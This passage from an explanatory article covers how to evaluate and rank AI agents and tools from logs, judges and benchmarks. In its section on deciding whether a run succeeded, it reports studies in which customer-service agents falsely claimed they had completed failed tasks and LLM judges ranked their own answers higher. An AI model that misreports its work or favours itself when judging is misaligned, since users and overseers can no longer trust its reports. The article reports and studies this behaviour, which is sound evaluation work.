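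If the router never explores, weighting fails completely. For example, if it sends every hard task to A and every easy task to B, the log has no runs of A on easy tasks to give extra weight to. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) says that existing estimators "fail drastically" when the system that produced the log made no random choices. LinUCB has this problem even though it explores, because it always picks the tool with the highest score, so each choice has a probability of 1 given what the algorithm knew at the time.

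A larger log doesn't show how a tool performs on tasks it never receives. *Beyond IPS* (2026), a study of ad-ranking systems, recommends live A/B tests for options that the logs cover poorly. A router can also make a small share of choices at random, as in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026). If the router picks at random among ten tools 5% of the time, every tool has at least a 0.5% chance of getting any task. The largest possible weight is then 1/0.005, or 200, so one lucky success could count as 200 tasks.

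Another approach is to look up what a different tool did on the same task. This works well for single questions, and the experiments that replayed stored answers relied on it. It doesn't work when a workflow switches tools partway through, because the new tool's first action changes everything that follows.

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, tested how well one model's logs predict another model's actions and results by copying software repair jobs partway through and having another model continue them. When the switch came 30% of the way in, the new model's first action differed from the logged one in about three-quarters of cases. The logged actions remained accurate for only 3% to 8% of the rest of the job. Predictions from the logs were wrong in all five cases where either the predicted or the actual result was a success. The study provides strong evidence that the actions diverged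 but weak evidence about outcomes, since there were only five such cases and both models were small and solved at most 3% of the tasks.

Weighting helps little here because the weights multiply at every step. If the new model is half as likely as the old one to take each logged action, a ten-step run gets a weight of 1/1,024. Gonuguntla's method, which restores the job's state and runs the new model from there, is more reliable. The restored state matched the original in 707 of 708 tests. However, the method requires a job that can run in isolation, because an agent that has emailed a customer or refunded a payment can't repeat that step harmlessly.

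### Which step failed

If the shop owner receives a picture with three cups, the picture alone doesn't show whether the generator drew the extra one or the editor added it. Blaming both tools would lower a good tool's score because it worked alongside a bad one. Failure attribution means looking for the decisive error, usually defined as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the job succeed.

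*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps used the results of earlier ones. The model then identifies suspicious steps, traces their causes and effects, and picks the decisive error. The table compares this method with asking a model about the whole record at once, using 184 failed runs from the Who&When benchmark. The ranges cover three models.

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Within three steps |
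|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about the whole record | 62–63% | 15–18% | 61–73% |
| DeFA | 69–72% | 49–53% | 69–72% |

The simple question is nearly as useful to a programmer who will read the nearby steps anyway. But a ranking depends on identifying the right agent, and even DeFA identifies the wrong one about 30% of the time. Suppose a generator causes 80 failures and an editor causes 20. If the method attributes 30% of each tool's failures to the other, the counts become 62 for the generator and 38 for the editor. The order is still right, but the difference is much smaller. If the method instead attributes 60% of the generator's failures to the editor and makes no other mistakes, the counts become 32 for the generator and 68 for the editor, which reverses the ranking.

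DeFA finds the faulty step 76% to 80% of the time on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark in which researchers planted the errors. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that planted errors can be easy to spot from the wording of the faulty step. In the two Who&When Pro systems that record the agent's reasoning, a simple word-based classifier found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps by reading each step alone. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A method's score on planted errors may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work on real logs.

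Recent models still have difficulty diagnosing real failures. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 270 failed runs by agents that use computers or act in simulated physical environments. The best combination, GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness, scored 39 out of 100 for locating the source of the error and 76 for supporting its diagnosis with evidence, so a well-supported diagnosis can still point to the wrong step.

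Knowing which tool causes most failures isn't enough to decide which one to replace. Suppose the generator causes 30 failures and the editor causes 10. If the best available new generator would prevent only 2 failures and a new editor would prevent 8, replacing the editor is the better choice.

*IF-MAP* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates which agent in a workflow is most worth improving. The method changes one agent's instructions in up to ten ways, runs the whole workflow each time and measures how much the final result changes. It adjusts for the size of each change in wording, then fits a simple linear model to estimate how strongly the workflow responds to each agent, and ranks the agents from strongest response to weakest.

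They tested this on six workflows by upgrading the chosen agent to each of five stronger models. The average gain ranged from 7.6 to 16.4 percentage points, depending on the new model, compared with 3.8 to 8.6 for an agent picked at random. Across all five models, the gain averaged 12.4 points with IF-MAP, 10.8 with the best failure-attribution method and 6.4 with a random choice. Failure attribution is therefore an imperfect way to choose which agent to upgrade, but much better than choosing at random.

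IF-MAP needs new runs on tasks with known answers, so old logs alone are not enough. With only three changes per agent, its average gain fell to 6.7 points, little better than chance. The linear model also assumes that the opposite of a harmful change would improve results, but an agent that already works almost perfectly may have no such improvement available.

Testing one tool on known inputs makes it much clearer which tool is responsible for a result, because no earlier tool can have caused a failure. But Gravara and colleagues found that separate scores can be very poor predictors of which tools work well together. To learn the effect of replacing a tool, an evaluator should test the replacement in the whole workflow.

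### Deciding whether a run succeeded

An agent's own report is an especially risky measure of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight families of models. In 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, the agent said it had completed the task when the database showed otherwise. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, this happened in only 3% of failures.

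False claims of success can change a ranking because some models make them much more often than others. Across the eight families, the share of failures with such a claim ranged from 13% to 79%. Two agents that each complete 80% of jobs would report success rates of about 83% and 96% if they made false claims at the lowest and highest of these rates.

Checking the database solves this problem when the job has a definite outcome, such as a refund. For a picture or a report, the evaluator usually needs a person's opinion, and most users don't give one. Suppose a tool does 1,000 jobs and users rate 400 of them, 320 favourably. The success rate among rated jobs is 80%, but the rate for all jobs could be from 32% to 92%. Asking users to rate a random sample of jobs helps, although some won't answer. Users can also approve work with faults they haven't noticed.

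LLM judges can assess every run, but they need the right evidence. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct customer-service runs and gave the runs to a 14-billion-parameter model to judge. Given only the request and the final reply, the model flagged 34% to 76% of the faults in four categories that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often, so it was not distinguishing faulty runs from correct ones. When given every step and told to check each one, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs, but it still missed most of the false promises that Mohammadi added to replies.

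Some judges do well on realistic tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested 30 judges on 931 runs by agents that operate phones. The best judge for each of six benchmarks was right 88% to 99% of the time. Judges missed some successes because they relied too much on the last screenshot, or because the change they were looking for wasn't visible on screen. But Advani's judges were poor at detecting false claims of success. Given one false and one real success, the best judge would have ranked the false one as more suspicious only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier trained on the words in the runs reached 83%. The judges in that test included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may do better.

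Even an accurate judge can distort a ranking if its errors favour some tools. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did on average, and the mean gap was 1.22 places. Differences in quality cancel out because all the judges rank the same answer. The gap measures disagreement between judges rather than distance from a doctor's opinion, but it is unlikely to be a coincidence that all eight models favoured their own answers.

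Judges also favour related models and are sensitive to presentation. In a test of older open models, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges gave models from their own family 3 to 8 points more support than other judges did. In 55% of comparisons, the judge changed its choice when the two answers swapped places. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) added fake academic citations to wrong answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 then picked the right answer only 79% of the time. Warning it about the bias raised this to 91%, and asking it to review its own decision raised it to 84%.

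Each remedy has a drawback. A warning works best when the evaluator knows which bias to expect. Judging the answers in both orders and averaging the results cancels a preference for the first answer, but Awuni and colleagues point out that a verdict that reverses with the order becomes a tie, which also discards any real difference in quality. A panel of judges from different companies reduces favouritism towards one model, but its members may share other mistakes.

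The best safeguard, as with Schultzberg's support agent, is to have people label a random sample of every tool's outputs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses trusted labels to correct a judge's scores, but a correction learned from one tool's outputs may be wrong for another's.

Benchmarks that check code with tests or inspect a database avoid many of these problems, though the tests can be faulty too. Benchmarks for images and open-ended writing often use LLM judges, which have the same biases. If the outputs are available, other researchers can at least regrade them with a different judge.

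### Enough runs before the tool changes

Suppose a developer wants to find out whether a tool with an 80% success rate is worse than one with an 85% rate. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Each tool then needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900 runs.

The first two numbers come from the normal distribution and set the error rates. The next part measures how much individual results vary, and the last is the square of the difference. Detecting a difference half as large therefore takes roughly four times as many runs. The table shows how long the runs take if each tool does 20 jobs a day.

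| Success rates | Runs per tool | Time at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 200 | 10 days |
| 80% and 85% | 900 | 45 days |
| 80% and 82% | 6,000 | 10 months |
| 80% and 81% | 24,600 | over 3 years |

A tool can change a lot in the 45 days a developer spends collecting runs. In the data from Pinna and colleagues, Devin's acceptance rate rose unevenly, by an average of 0.77 percentage points a week. At that rate, it would close a five-point gap in about six and a half weeks. An older average might also combine results from two versions of a tool, as it did for the review bot Qodo.

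Real logs often contain less information than their size suggests. Runs from the same project tend to succeed or fail together, since they share code, users and reviewers. If 900 runs come from 90 projects with ten runs each, and results within a project have a correlation of 0.2, they provide only about as much information as 320 independent runs. Comparing more tools also requires more runs. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a standard correction for that many comparisons raises the number of runs needed per tool from 900 to about 1,900.

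Giving both tools the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed to compare them, because it removes variation in task difficulty. If one tool succeeds where the other fails on 10% of tasks, and the reverse happens on 5%, about 470 shared tasks are enough to detect the five-point difference. Benchmarks can compare tools efficiently for the same reason. During real work, this approach requires running both tools on every shared task and having someone assess both results.

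A developer can run hundreds of benchmark tasks in a day and repeat them after every update, so benchmarks are better than live records for measuring small differences between current versions. But a benchmark may miss a fault that affects only long sessions or one group of servers. Live records are better for noticing large, sudden failures in real use.

A developer choosing between two tools may not need to confirm a five-point difference between them. If the tools cost the same and mistakes are easy to fix, picking the slightly worse one does little harm. Spending six weeks testing them may waste more time than choosing the worse tool would.

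### Logs that outsiders can't see

A company can make its tool look better without putting anything false in the log. If the company behind tool A in the first example gave it 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, its success rate would rise from 63% to 87% with no improvement in the tool. Publishing the number of successes and attempts for each kind of task would expose this, unless the company had also chosen definitions of "hard" and "easy" that favored its tool.

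Users and tool makers can also manipulate public records. Zhang and colleagues argue that CodeReviewBench is hard to game because a company would have to change what developers do across many projects. Their cap on pull requests from any one author and project helps, but a company could still use many projects or have its bot suggest only easy fixes. Companies can manipulate fixed benchmarks in a different way, by tuning their tools to the test.

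CodeReviewBench can publish much of its evidence because it uses public pull requests, but most companies' logs contain private code, customer records or personal conversations. Mao and colleagues warn that transcripts may contain sensitive material and that people should send only authorised data to outside services for judging. Privacy therefore restricts the use of LLM judges as well as publication.

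A company could instead release summary counts by task type, tool version and outcome, along with the router's selection probabilities and the number of runs that nobody judged. It might have to combine small groups so that nobody could identify a customer. Outsiders could then check for unequal assignment and recalculate the ranking, but they couldn't check whether the company had judged the outputs correctly. An independent auditor with access to a random sample could do that, though the public would have to trust the auditor.

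Releasing the data lets others repeat a calculation, but they may not be able to reproduce the original runs. Gonuguntla had two models continue their own interrupted jobs at temperature 0. One departed from its original actions in over 90% of cases and the other in about half. A judge's verdicts can change too. Mohammadi repeated a test with the same judge model and prompt on newer software. In the four fault categories where the replies were unchanged, the judge flagged 34% to 76% of faults the first time and 20% to 26% the second. Storing the original outputs and verdicts lets others check the analysis even when they can't reproduce them.

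Anyone can rerun a public benchmark on a new tool, but outsiders cannot do the same with a company's past work. Private benchmarks such as CursorBench lack much of this advantage. Reproducing an old result on any benchmark also requires the provider to still offer the tool version that produced it.
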